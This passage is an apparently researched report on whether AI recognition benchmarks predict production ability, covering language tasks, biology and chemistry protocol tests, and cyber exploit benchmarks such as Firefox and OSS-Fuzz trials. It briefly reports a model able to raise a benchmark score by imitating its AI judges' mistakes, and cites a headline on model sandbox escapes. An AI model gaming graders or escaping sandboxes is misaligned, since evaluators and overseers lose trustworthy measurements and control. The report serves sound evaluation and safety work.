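Models judge quality better when they have a genuine example to compare with. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models write short passages in the style of a particular time and place, such as a line of dialogue from a Victorian novel. The best model scored 71.7 on a scale where authentic passages averaged 90. The researchers then showed each model its own weak answers alongside the authentic text. The reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, picked the authentic text 71% to 84% of the time. They could often explain what was wrong with their own version, such as too many "thees" and "thous."

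### When models produce more than they understand

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) describes the opposite pattern and proposes that models learn to produce good work without the understanding that people would need to produce it. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a convincing story about three friends who spend years sketching designs for a house, but when asked about it, GPT-4 answered that the friends had sketched only one design.

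The study compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. On ten of the sets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing a response and worse at choosing the right one from a list. The models were particularly bad at choosing when the other options were only subtly wrong. On one summarization task, GPT-4 chose correctly every time when the other summaries were off-topic, but only 19% of the time when they were close to the correct one.

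The hypothesis predicts that if a person and a model produce equally good work, the person will understand it noticeably better. The model may still find recognition easier than production, as people usually do. In the study's image tests, models scored higher at choosing pictures than at making them. The researchers assumed, without testing, that people can answer simple questions about their own writing almost perfectly.

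Underwood and colleagues note that their result conflicts with the paradox. They suggest that reasoning models may have changed how the two abilities compare, or that historical writing may be easier to criticize than to produce. The way researchers ask for a judgment probably matters as well. In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of a set of Indian riddles and then had to judge whether each of its answers was correct. It confirmed all of its right answers and more than 95% of its wrong ones. Underwood and colleagues' models were shown the authentic text, while Gemini had only its own answer. Multiple-choice tests also show the model the correct answer, so they may overstate how well it can judge its own work without one.

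Production can also be easier than recognition because the producer has more choice. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) makes this argument about formal grammars, the sets of rules that define which strings of symbols belong to a language. Producing a valid string is trivial when any valid string will do, whereas recognition is always constrained because someone else has chosen the string. But production becomes as hard as recognition, or harder, once the result has to meet tight requirements. Similarly, a baker who can make only one kind of loaf will fail a general exam on bread but can still produce an excellent loaf if any kind will do. The same baker may be unable to make a gluten-free loaf by noon.

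Recognition is usually easier than production when both concern the same question and the correct answer is shown. But recognition isn't a prerequisite for production. A model can fail many questions about a subject and still have one reliable way of doing something in it. This weakens the case for treating a low recognition score as proof that a model can't produce anything useful, though a model that fails most questions on a subject is still unlikely to be good at demanding work in it.

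### What exams for people show

Recognition is usually easier for people too. In 2024, Mee and colleagues compared multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test for medical students. Underwood and colleagues cite the study as evidence that choosing an answer is easier than supplying one.

Psychologists have long studied the same difference in memory. In a 1973 study by Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson, participants failed to recognize some words from a list they had studied, but later recalled them when given the cues that had originally accompanied them. This result contradicts a classic account of recall, in which a person first brings possible answers to mind and then recognizes the right one. On that account, recall should never succeed where recognition fails. Many psychologists now think that recall and recognition rely on partly different processes.

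Written questions can be harder than multiple-choice ones and still rank people in the same order. In 2003, the education researcher Michael C. Rodriguez combined the results of 29 studies that compared the two formats. After he corrected for measurement error, the scores were almost perfectly correlated when the questions had the same wording. The correlation was lower when the wording differed, particularly with essays. A school that wants to know which students have learned the most may therefore do nearly as well with multiple choice as with short written answers.

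Evidence that a test works for people is weaker support for testing AI models in the same way. Students who study a subject tend to get better at recognizing and recalling it together, and *The Generative AI Paradox* found that the two abilities were more closely linked in people than in GPT-4. A model's developers can also train it on one format much more than the other.

In 1990, the medical educator George Miller described clinical competence as a pyramid with four levels: *knows*, *knows how*, *shows how* and *does*. A baker who *knows* can say that yeast makes dough rise. One who *knows how* can explain what to do when it hasn't risen. A baker *shows how* by making a loaf in front of an examiner, and *does* by making good loaves in everyday work when nobody is checking. Medical schools test the first two levels with written exams and the third with simulated patients. Testing the top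 level requires observing doctors at work.

Multiple-choice questions can test the second level ("knows how") if they describe a realistic problem, as the troubleshooting questions in the Virology Capabilities Test do, but they can't test the third ("shows how"). The pyramid also describes a single person, whereas uplift involves a person and a model. The model may perform at the second level, but the person still has to perform at the third when the work is physical.

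### What twenty tries can do

When checking is cheap, a model that usually fails can still be useful. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of producing a correct seating plan for the dinner party on each try, and the host checks every plan in a few seconds. The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries, each with probability *p*, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in twenty tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 45 tries it reaches 90%. A test that allows one attempt would give a success rate of 5%, which is correct but would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the host will end up with a plan.

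Repeated tries barely help a model whose chance of success on each one is too small. If that chance is one in 50 million, twenty tries will almost certainly all fail. Razin and colleagues call a model an "efficient generator" if its chance of a correct answer shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of the problem's length. The number of tries it needs then grows at a manageable rate as problems get longer.

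The calculation also assumes that each try is quick. Twenty tries take less than two minutes at five seconds each, but more than a year at three weeks each. A computer can often test a program in moments, while a laboratory experiment may take days or weeks to reveal a mistake.

The tries must also be independent, and a model that has misunderstood the guest list will probably repeat the mistake. An average success rate of 5% may also hide large differences between guest lists. If the model has a 10% chance on half of the lists and no chance on the rest, twenty tries will produce a correct plan for only about 44% of all lists. If it always solves 5% of the lists and never solves the others, twenty tries will solve no more lists than one try.

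The pruned model in Wen and colleagues' study answered 37.8% of questions correctly with its single most likely answer. If every try on every question had independently had that chance of being correct, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer for 99% of questions. They actually did so for 56.3%. Of the questions the model first got wrong, ten tries produced a correct answer for 59% in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu.

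Wen and colleagues could count these successes because they had an answer key. A user without one needs another way to tell which of the ten answers is right. A host who makes no mistakes has a 64% chance of finding a correct seating plan within twenty tries. If a tired host accepts one in ten wrong plans and stops at the first plan accepted, that chance falls to 33%. Gemini was far worse at checking its riddle answers, and discarding every answer it rejected would have raised the share of correct answers from 39% to about 40%.

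Attempts that build on each other can also do better than independent ones. Anthropic has used AI agents to look for ways to correct specific faults in other models, such as a tendency to deceive. An agent proposes a method, trains the other model for about 30 minutes, measures the result on a benchmark and tries to improve on it, over many rounds. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate because an objective benchmark shows whether a fix works, so the process doesn't depend on a person noticing the agent's mistakes.

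## Biology and chemistry: from choosing answers to protocols and designs

Most experiments on the recognition-production gap have used medical questions, invented facts or puzzles. Laboratory biology has only a few direct comparisons between recognition and production, but many tests in which a model writes an answer, a design or a program. Some of those tests also check whether the result works, which is the third premise in inferring risk from a score.

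### The same questions with and without options

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (2026), Lee, Worland and colleagues at RAND asked seven AI agents 61 questions about which biological software, such as a program that designs proteins, would be most useful for a task. In one version the agents picked from a list of 53 programs, and in the other they had to name a program themselves. They could search the web in both.

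All seven agents did slightly better with the list of options on the 32 questions about what a program does. Six scored above 80% with it, and many stayed at or near 80% without it. The other 29 questions described a specific design goal and left the agent to work out what kind of program would help. Scores on these were much lower, many between 30% and 70%, and again usually a little higher with the list. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that refused almost nothing also did worse. Removing the options therefore lowered scores less than asking about a realistic goal did, although the two sets covered different material and the second may have been harder.

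This gap is far smaller than the 31 points that twelve models lost on medical questions. One reason is that a blind guess among 53 programs is rarely right, so the list didn't help much through lucky guesses. The web searches probably mattered more, because an agent that can't recall a program's name can look it up. The marking was also more generous without the list, because Lee and colleagues accepted any program that was suitable and specific enough, even if it wasn't among the 53. The agents' unaided recall may have been worse than their open-ended scores suggest.

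The study can't show whether the two formats rank models in the same order. It gives individual models' scores only in a chart. A score of 80% on 32 questions also has a standard error of about seven points, so the order of six models that all scored above 80% would be partly chance in either format.

OpenAI has made a similar pair of tests from ProtocolQA, LAB-Bench's questions about errors in published protocols. Each question describes the result of following a faulty protocol and asks how to fix the protocol. OpenAI turned 108 of the multiple-choice questions into short-answer ones, which it considers harder and more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a score of 43.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of three models released in July, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 41.4% for the model released in September. Both scores are below 54%, the 80th-percentile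 score among 19 scientists with PhDs.

The biology sections of both documents leave out these models' scores on the original multiple-choice questions, so readers can't tell how much the answer options raised scores or whether the models would rank in the same order with them. Such omissions are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares developers' reports with STREAM, a checklist of 23 disclosures about chemical and biological tests. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI's report on an earlier model, o3, at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable items.

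An older model from another company provides a rough substitute for the missing score. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nova Premier scored 48% on ProtocolQA with answer options. GPT-6 Astra, which is more than a year newer, scored 45.4% without them, even when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. The options probably make these questions considerably easier, but the companies may also have run and graded the test differently.

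### Finding the mistake in a protocol

Krishna and colleagues also ran Nova Premier and its predecessor, Nova Pro, on three other tests.

| Test | Format | Nova Pro | Nova Premier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | Four options | 82% | 84% |
| WMDP, chemistry | Four options | 63% | 66% |
| ProtocolQA | Multiple choice | 34% | 48% |
| BioLP-Bench | Open answer | 10% | 23% |

BioLP-Bench (2024) has 800 items based on 11 common laboratory procedures. The model reads a protocol that contains harmless changes and a mistake serious enough to make the experiment fail, and must identify the mistake. A language model then grades the answer. The benchmark tests whether a model can diagnose a protocol that someone else wrote, although Krishna and colleagues describe it as a test of writing long plans. A model could do well on it and still be unable to write a good protocol from scratch.

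Nova Premier's score falls by 61 points between the first and last rows. Of those, 36 points separate WMDP from ProtocolQA. Both are multiple choice, so much of the fall must come from the subject matter, since troubleshooting a procedure is harder than answering factual questions about biology. The remaining 25 points separate ProtocolQA from BioLP-Bench and reflect the lack of answer options in BioLP-Bench, along with other differences between the two tests.

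The newer model did better on all four tests, but two models are too few to show that tests of recognition and production usually rank models the same way. The sizes of the improvements are more informative. Nova Premier gained two points on WMDP's biology questions, while its score on BioLP-Bench more than doubled, so WMDP alone would have shown almost no difference between the models.

Similarly, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists scores of only 12.5% to 25% on BioLP-Bench for the four open models that scored 78% to 86% on WMDP's biology questions. A high WMDP score did not guarantee that a model could find a mistake in a protocol.

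All of these models are well behind the current best. For newer models, OpenAI uses TroubleshootingBench, which it built from procedures that aren't available online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to substantially change at least several steps. They wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing a realistic error and describing how the experiment failed. The model has to explain the problem in a short answer.

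The table shows GPT-6 Astra's results on this and three other tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model could help novices. The expert mark is the 80th-percentile expert score, except on the tacit knowledge test, where it is the score from combining the experts' most common answers. OpenAI reports two scores for each test, one counting refusals as wrong and the other counting them as right. The column between them is calculated from those two scores and excludes refused questions, as SecureBio does in its own tests.

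| Test | Format | Expert mark | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Choice of all correct statements | 31% | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Tacit knowledge | Four options | 80% | 63% | 86% | 90% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Short answer | 54% | 41% | 43% | 45% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short answer | 36% | 48% | 57% | 63% |

How refusals are scored changes the verdict only on the tacit knowledge test, where Astra refused about a quarter of the questions. Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit, which is a sensible basis for a cautious decision but a poor estimate of ability. Leaving them out gives a fair estimate only if the model would have done as well on those questions as on the ones it answered. If it tends to refuse the most specialized questions, that estimate is too high.

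Astra beat the expert mark on one short-answer test, TroubleshootingBench, whose protocols aren't online, and missed it on the other, ProtocolQA, which uses well-known published ones. The opposite would have been more likely if the model had relied mainly on memorized protocols. However, the experts' scores also differed between the tests, and both groups were small (19 people for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench). The experts may have been unfamiliar with the private protocols, since each laboratory works in its own way.

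OpenAI thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation and is considering retiring it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%, lower than the earlier GPT-5.5, so scores have stopped rising. But unless the answer key or the grader is badly flawed, a model scoring about 50% still has room to improve, and the models may instead have stopped getting better at this kind of troubleshooting.

### Whether the same models stay on top

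SecureBio gives many models both recognition and production tests before their release. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a recognition test. In World-Class Bio, a production test, the model writes answers to 96 questions about biology that only a handful of specialists would know.

In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on VCT, the highest score SecureBio had seen on this test of selecting statements. On World-Class Bio, which requires written answers, it scored 53.2%, behind three earlier OpenAI models, including GPT-5.4 at 57.2%. GPT-6 Astra also set a new record on VCT, with 57.8% compared with about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on World-Class Bio, with 61.6% compared with 67.6%.

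Using VCT to predict which model would write the better expert answers would have given the wrong result in both cases, so the recognition score was little help in comparing models this close in ability. These reversals don't show that the answer format was responsible, because the two tests cover different parts of biology. Refusals also complicate the first case, because the three earlier models refused about 16% of the World-Class Bio questions and SecureBio left those questions out of their scores.

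Scores on longer tasks can change differently from scores on question-answering tests. SecureBio's ReproBAIT asks an agent to rebuild a biological AI model from the paper that describes it, which takes many steps of coding and training. A helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same six tasks. Astra was therefore better than its predecessor at a long computational project, although it was worse at answering rare expert questions. GPT-5.6 Sol had improved more at answering questions. Its World-Class Bio score was about nine points higher than GPT-5.5's, while OpenAI describes SecureBio's findings on agentic tasks as more incremental gains.

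SecureBio also has its own biologists work with the models, which can reveal weaknesses that test scores don't show. GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* concludes that the model gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, but that they still had to make up for its limited judgment and perspective.

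### Designing DNA and programming a robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes SecureBio's test of practical laboratory biology on a computer. In each of its three tasks, an agent with tools produces a file that software can check. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence. In the second, it writes a program for a liquid-handling robot to join pieces of DNA by a standard method. The third is a sensitive design task with no published procedure.

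Eight models attempted each task ten times. For comparison, biologists with PhDs or similar experience and at least two years of programming experience spent 175 hours in total on the same tasks, with up to five hours for each. Four of the models refused all or nearly all of the sensitive task. The table shows the scores of the other four, where 1 is perfect.

| | DNA design | Robot program | Sensitive design task |
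|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, on average | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

The scores include partial credit, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three in four attempts succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got perfect scores on the robot program, meaning that every attempt met every requirement, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the same on the DNA designs it didn't refuse.

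Liu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the sensitive task to its need for a new idea, while the methods for the other two tasks are well documented. The expert scores give this some support. Experts found the sensitive task about as hard as the robot program, but three of the four models in the table did clearly or somewhat worse on it. Still, one task is little evidence about new reasoning in general, and it may differ from the other two in other ways.

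Success on one production task also did not reliably predict success on another. Claude Sonnet 4 was roughly level with Gemini at designing DNA but had the lowest score in the table on the sensitive task. It also had the lowest score on the robot program, although that score varied too much between attempts for the ranking to be certain. Results differed this much between tests from the same benchmark and in the same format, so some of the difference between recognition and production results is probably not due to format.

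All the models outperformed the median expert, but this result overstates their advantage in biology. An expert would normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand, whereas ABC-Bench required code. Liu and colleagues corrected simple typing errors in the experts' programs before scoring them, but other coding mistakes remained. They think the experts might also have done better with early feedback. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that the sensitive task is the more relevant comparison, because it depended least on coding and experts were most competitive on it. Claude Sonnet 4 scored only slightly better than a typical expert on that task.

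Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a laboratory, because a program that passes a software check may still fail there. In June 2025, they gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions for a commercial kit, photographs of the robot's work surface, and the positions and concentrations of the materials. The model calculated the volumes and wrote the program. When the program wouldn't start, a person gave the model the error message and no other advice, and the model usually fixed the problem in one try. Nobody changed a program once it had started.

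All three experiments produced the intended DNA, which the researchers confirmed by sequencing. The model had been less reliable in simulation, apparently because it didn't always check its program there, whereas in the laboratory it kept receiving error messages until the program ran. The simulation had therefore underestimated what the model could do with a patient assistant.

This is the most direct evidence that something a model writes can work in a biology laboratory, but it is limited. Three successes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 37%. The kit was standard and came with instructions and its own test material, and the robot did the handling that a beginner might get wrong. SecureBio stresses that the benchmark does not cover many technical and practical barriers to causing harm.

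### Designs that nobody has made

Lee and colleagues also tested whether agents could operate biological software, in addition to choosing it. In one task, agents had to reproduce a calculation from a published paper using the paper's code. Many of the models that didn't refuse succeeded in most of their ten attempts, and the failures often resulted from one small mistake. In another task, agents used a protein-design program to redesign a harmless fluorescent protein. The best models could meet all six requirements, which included using the right parts of the program and producing a protein that was the right length and different enough from the original.

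Those requirements did not include making the protein glow. Published research identifies 16 of its building blocks as important for glowing, and agents that had to find these for themselves often kept only some of them. According to the software, the finished designs were similar in shape to the original, but Lee and colleagues never made them and warn against assuming that they would function. They intended only to test whether agents could operate the software, which is a smaller achievement than designing a protein that works.

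OpenAI comes closer to testing function by comparing models' predictions with unpublished laboratory measurements. In one test, researchers had measured how 411 single changes to a human protein affected its activity. The model received about half the results and had to predict the rest. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for about 40% of the variation, below the provisional threshold of 60%. The model couldn't have looked up the answers, and no grader had to judge whether its reasoning sounded right.

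A related test is an exception to the rule that recognition is easier than production. The model saw five proteins that biologists had designed to attach to the same target and had to pick out those that actually attached. Exactly one did in each task, but the model wasn't told this. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 7.6% of the tasks within four tries, and GPT-6 Astra solved none. Both models did far better at writing short answers about faulty protocols, even though the protein test showed them the correct answer among the options. Recognition is easy when a model has read about the answer or can check it quickly, but it can be extremely hard when finding out would take an experiment.

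### Grading a protocol that nobody carries out

Because laboratory work is slow and expensive, testers nearly always judge protocols as text. *BioPlanner* (2023) gives two reasons why this is difficult. Tiny differences in the instructions can change the result of an experiment, and two correct protocols may look quite different because they vary in how much detail they include.

*BioPlanner* gets around this by turning protocols into something like a computer program. The model receives a short description of the experiment and a list of permitted operations, and must assemble the procedure from them. Software can then compare the result with the original protocol. But the list gives the model hints. A baker who sees "knead," "rest" and "bake" among the permitted steps is less likely to forget to rest the dough. The test therefore falls between recognition and production. The researchers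 also had GPT-4 design one experiment this way and carried it out successfully in a laboratory.

Most other tests of writing use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Rubrics matter most in long-form virology tasks, in which a model writes a whole procedure and a grader checks it for the necessary steps. A procedure that would fail can still get a high mark. Suppose a procedure has 20 essential steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Its average mark will be 95%, but only 36% of its procedures will have every step right, and that is the figure that matters if one wrong step is enough to ruin the experiment.

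A rubric that lists only desirable points also rewards a model for mentioning everything that could be relevant. World-Class Bio discourages this by listing things that an answer must not contain, too. That should catch the errors its authors expected, but a plausible mistake that nobody thought of will still get through. Rubrics can also penalize a sound method that the author hadn't considered.

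Using another AI model as the judge adds a further problem, because a model's score can rise without the model getting better at biology. OpenAI used to test whether models could design DNA that certain proteins would attach to, and it scored the designs with AI models that predict attachment. It has decided to retire the test, partly because a model could raise its score by learning to imitate the judges' mistakes.

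It is hard to say how much rubrics overrate protocols, because measuring this would require carrying out a large sample of graded protocols, including some with low marks, and comparing the marks with the results. Neither the single experiment in *BioPlanner* nor the three robot experiments did this. The robot experiments turned out better than software had predicted, but a rubric for written text could easily give marks that are too high.

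Testers can compare models' answers more closely with real scientific work without running an experiment. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark based on scientists' real requests to AI agents, describes BenchBench-Protocol, which takes its questions from corrections scientists made to published protocols. This answers Ho and Berg's worry that errors invented for a test may not resemble real ones. SecureBio's biologists asked GPT-5.5 to plan experiments for a set of samples that they knew had been used in an unpublished study. The model's plan largely matched what the researchers had done. This is good evidence of sensible planning, but it doesn't show whether the model could have supplied the details needed to carry out the plan.

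### Chemistry

Developers usually put chemical and biological weapons in one risk category, but nearly all the evidence on production comes from biology. Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP's biology questions and 66% on its chemistry questions, or 79% and 55% after correcting for guessing. The chemistry questions may be harder, so the lower score doesn't show that the model knows less chemistry.

The other two tests in the table of Nova results, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, are about biology, so Amazon's automated tests included a recognition score for chemistry but no production score to compare it with. From Nova Pro to Nova Premier, WMDP scores rose by three points in chemistry and two in biology. The BioLP-Bench score rose much more, which shows that WMDP gains indicate little about practical work, and there is no reason to expect them to be more informative in chemistry.

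OpenAI has published even less evidence on chemistry. Every named test in the biological and chemical sections of its GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra system cards is about biology. OpenAI says that it prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could be more severe, and that it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. Neither document contains a separate chemistry score, in either format, or data on how well the biological tests predict chemical ability.

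Biology scores are a reasonable indicator of chemistry ability if models improve at both subjects together, and general improvements in reasoning and tool use probably help with both. But the top-scoring model differs between biology tests, even ones with the same format, so these tests are unlikely to track chemistry ability more closely than they track one another. They also concentrate on biology laboratory skills, such as troubleshooting virology experiments, which may have little to do with planning a chemical synthesis.

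The omission has mattered little so far at OpenAI's lower threshold, which concerns help for novices, because the company already treats its models as having reached it in the combined category. The omission matters more at the higher threshold, where OpenAI uses low scores on biological design tests as evidence that GPT-6 Astra doesn't need stronger safeguards. Poor predictions about proteins are weak evidence that a model would also be poor at designing a chemical.

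Researchers have begun to build tests that use harmless material and could fill the gap. *K-Bench* lists ChemReason-Bench as the experimental chemistry counterpart to the tests of biological protocols. A more direct check would give several models the same benign chemistry problems, with and without answer options, and then have a chemist or a robot carry out the procedures they write.

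## Cybersecurity: from spotting a flaw to a working exploit

Scientists have carried out very few of the biology protocols that models write, so judgments about whether they would work come mostly from graders who read the text. In cybersecurity, testers can run a model's program, and they have done so thousands of times. The results show that a model can be excellent at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them, and that this gap can shrink within months.

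### The steps from knowledge to attack

A *vulnerability* is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do things its owner has forbidden. An *exploit* is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Tests of AI models separate several steps between knowing about security and completing an attack. The table compares these steps with the work of an inspector who checks an office building for ways to break in.

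| Step | The inspector | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | Passes a written exam on locks | Answers questions about security, such as those in WMDP |
| Finding a flaw | Notices that a window latch looks loose | Points to a mistake in a program's code |
| Triggering it | Opens the window from outside | Writes an input that makes the program crash |
| Exploiting it | Climbs in and comes back with a file from a locked cabinet | Writes a program that reads a secret or runs forbidden commands |
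| Completing an operation | Gets from the window to the basement safe | Works through a practice network, machine by machine, to a set goal |

A crash proves that a flaw exists, but not that an intruder could gain anything from it. Most older benchmarks stopped at a crash, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic researchers compare newer tests.

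Only the exam can test recognition. At every later step the model has to produce something itself, so a comparison between finding a flaw and exploiting it is between two kinds of production. None of the cyber tests that Anthropic ran on its models in June and September 2026 was multiple choice, so they can't show whether a good exam score would have predicted performance on the later steps.

### Results that a computer can check

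In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to attack part of the Firefox browser. An attempt counts as a full exploit if the model's program reads a secret and copies it to another folder, which the browser's rules forbid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reports that the model did this in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%. Claude Opus 4.8, which came out less than two weeks earlier, did it in 8.8%.

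With 250 trials, the margin of error on the 88.4% is about four percentage points, which is far more precise than any result the three robot experiments in biology could give. Scoring the Firefox exploits also didn't require a grader to judge whether they looked convincing.

Other tests use similar checks. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, covers 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. It divides an exploit into 16 abilities and checks each one automatically. For the harder abilities, it reruns the exploit under changed conditions so that a memorized answer fails. ExploitGym, which covers almost 900 flaws in widely used software, creates a new secret for each run.

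When a model looks for new flaws, a computer can confirm that a program crashed, but the people who maintain the program often still have to judge whether the crash matters for security. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found, of which only 22 were security flaws.

### How long the Firefox gap lasted

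Those 22 flaws came from a two-week search in early 2026. Anthropic first had Claude Opus 4.6 reproduce old Firefox flaws, which it did surprisingly well. Because the model might have read about those flaws in training, the company then asked it to find new ones. Opus 4.6 went through nearly 6,000 files. Mozilla rated 14 of the flaws as high-severity, almost a fifth as many as all the high-severity Firefox flaws it had fixed in 2025.

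Anthropic then asked the same model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. The model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Anthropic estimated that finding a flaw had cost about a tenth as much as exploiting one. In March, the company wrote that defenders had the advantage for now but that the gap was unlikely to last very long.

The gap between spotting a flaw and writing a working exploit lasted about a month. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, reports that the model wrote a full exploit in 70.8% of the Firefox trials. But Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. In its Opus line, the gap lasted about four and a half months. Opus 4.8 still rarely succeeded in May, while Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published on July 24, reports success in 52.4% of trials. By September,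 Mythos 5.1 had reached 98.0%.

The March test and the later ones were not identical, so the exact size of the improvement over Opus 4.6 is uncertain. In the later version, each trial starts from one of 50 groups of crashes, but the model can look through the available crashes and pick the most promising. A few easy flaws may therefore account for many of Mythos 5's successes, so its 88.4% success rate is not the share of flaws it could exploit. The tenfold difference between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 is more reliable, because both took the same test with the same supporting software.

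### Whether finding predicted exploiting

Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, named after a Google project that checks open-source software for flaws, measures how well a model can both find a flaw and exploit it. The model receives a starting point in an up-to-date program but no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find one, trigger it and get as far as it can towards an exploit. The test has about 830 targets, and the top grade requires taking control of what the program does. The table combines results from the June card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September.

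| Model | Month in 2026 | OSS-Fuzz: caused a crash or better | OSS-Fuzz: top grade | Firefox: full exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | 76.7% | 12 targets | 70.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | May | 61.5% | none | 8.8% |
| Mythos 5 | June | 80.0% | 13 targets | 88.4% |
| Opus 5 | July | 79.4% | 4 targets | 52.4% |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | 78.7% | 17 targets | 98.0% |

Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 showed no clear difference in how well they found flaws across 830 targets. But Mythos 5.1 wrote Firefox exploits almost twice as often as Opus 5 and earned the top OSS-Fuzz grade on four times as many targets. The flaw-finding scores alone gave no reason to expect these gaps.

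CyberGym, a public benchmark, was even less informative. In each of its 1,507 tasks, the model is given a description of a known flaw and must trigger it. Opus 4.8 succeeded on 78.1% of them, Mythos Preview on 83.1% and Mythos 5 on 83.8%. Opus 4.8's score was 93% of Mythos 5's, although it wrote Firefox exploits only a tenth as often. Anthropic had dropped CyberGym by September because it was saturated.

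The finding scores work better as a rough warning. A threshold of 70% on OSS-Fuzz crashes would have separated Opus 4.8 from the other four models, all of which exploited Firefox in more than half of their trials. But a good threshold is easy to choose once the results are known. A developer who took Opus 4.6's discovery of 22 new Firefox flaws as a sign that it could also exploit them would have been wrong, at least at the time, but would have had a few weeks' warning of Mythos Preview.

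Saturated benchmarks added to the confusion about Mythos Preview by hiding its lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons found Mythos Preview little better, but Epoch AI, a research group, points out that scores on many of the benchmarks in those comparisons were already close to the maximum. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview achieved an average of 9.9 of the 16 abilities, and GPT-5.5 achieved 4.4.

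In ExploitBench, Cheng and colleagues found that every model they tested could reach or trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview produced full exploits in the same setup, for 21 of the 41 flaws. On the benchmark's public leaderboard, one other model produced two, but only with its developer's own supporting software. Better elicitation can therefore matter, though urging a model to continue added little. When Mythos 5.1 stopped early and the test software told it to keep trying, its average rose from 11.8 to 12.6.

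Partial credit can hide the same difference. The Firefox test gives half a point for gaining partial control of the program. Opus 5 got at least that far in 87.2% of trials and Mythos 5 in 90.0%, a difference of about three points. The difference for full exploits was 36 points, because Mythos 5 went on to a full exploit in nearly all of those trials and Opus 5 did so in only 60% of them. The average scores would be 0.70 for Opus 5 and 0.89 for Mythos 5, a much smaller gap than the one in full exploits.

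A model's exploitation rate also depends on the test. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of the Firefox trials but earned the top OSS-Fuzz grade on only 2% of targets. In OSS-Fuzz, the model has to find its own flaw, and many of the flaws it can find may be impossible to exploit. Either figure could mislead readers about how dangerous the model is if quoted without a description of the test.

*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its November model is even better at finding flaws. Given the earlier results, this may not be a reliable guide to how much better the model has become at exploiting them.

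### Repairing flaws

Defenders need models that can repair flaws as well as find them. A repair must remove the flaw and leave the program working. Software can check both, although tests may miss some of the ways a program could break or remain vulnerable.

In March, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model had drafted repairs for Firefox, which Anthropic's researchers checked before passing them on. But on a benchmark from the security company Endor Labs, a later model, Claude Fable 5 (the public version of Mythos 5), scored 59.8% on keeping the software working and only 19.0% on security, so its code often worked but wasn't safe.

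Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which exploited Firefox in 88.4% of trials. Comparing that result with Fable 5's result on the Endor Labs repair test does not show that the model was much better at attack than at repair, because the two tests used different software and different flaws. Fable 5 also has safeguards that can block cybersecurity requests or pass them to Opus 4.8, and they sometimes interfere with defensive work, so Endor Labs may have measured the safeguards or the older model in some of its tasks. A second test is also desirable because Endor Labs sells security products and built the benchmark itself.

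### Crossing a practice network

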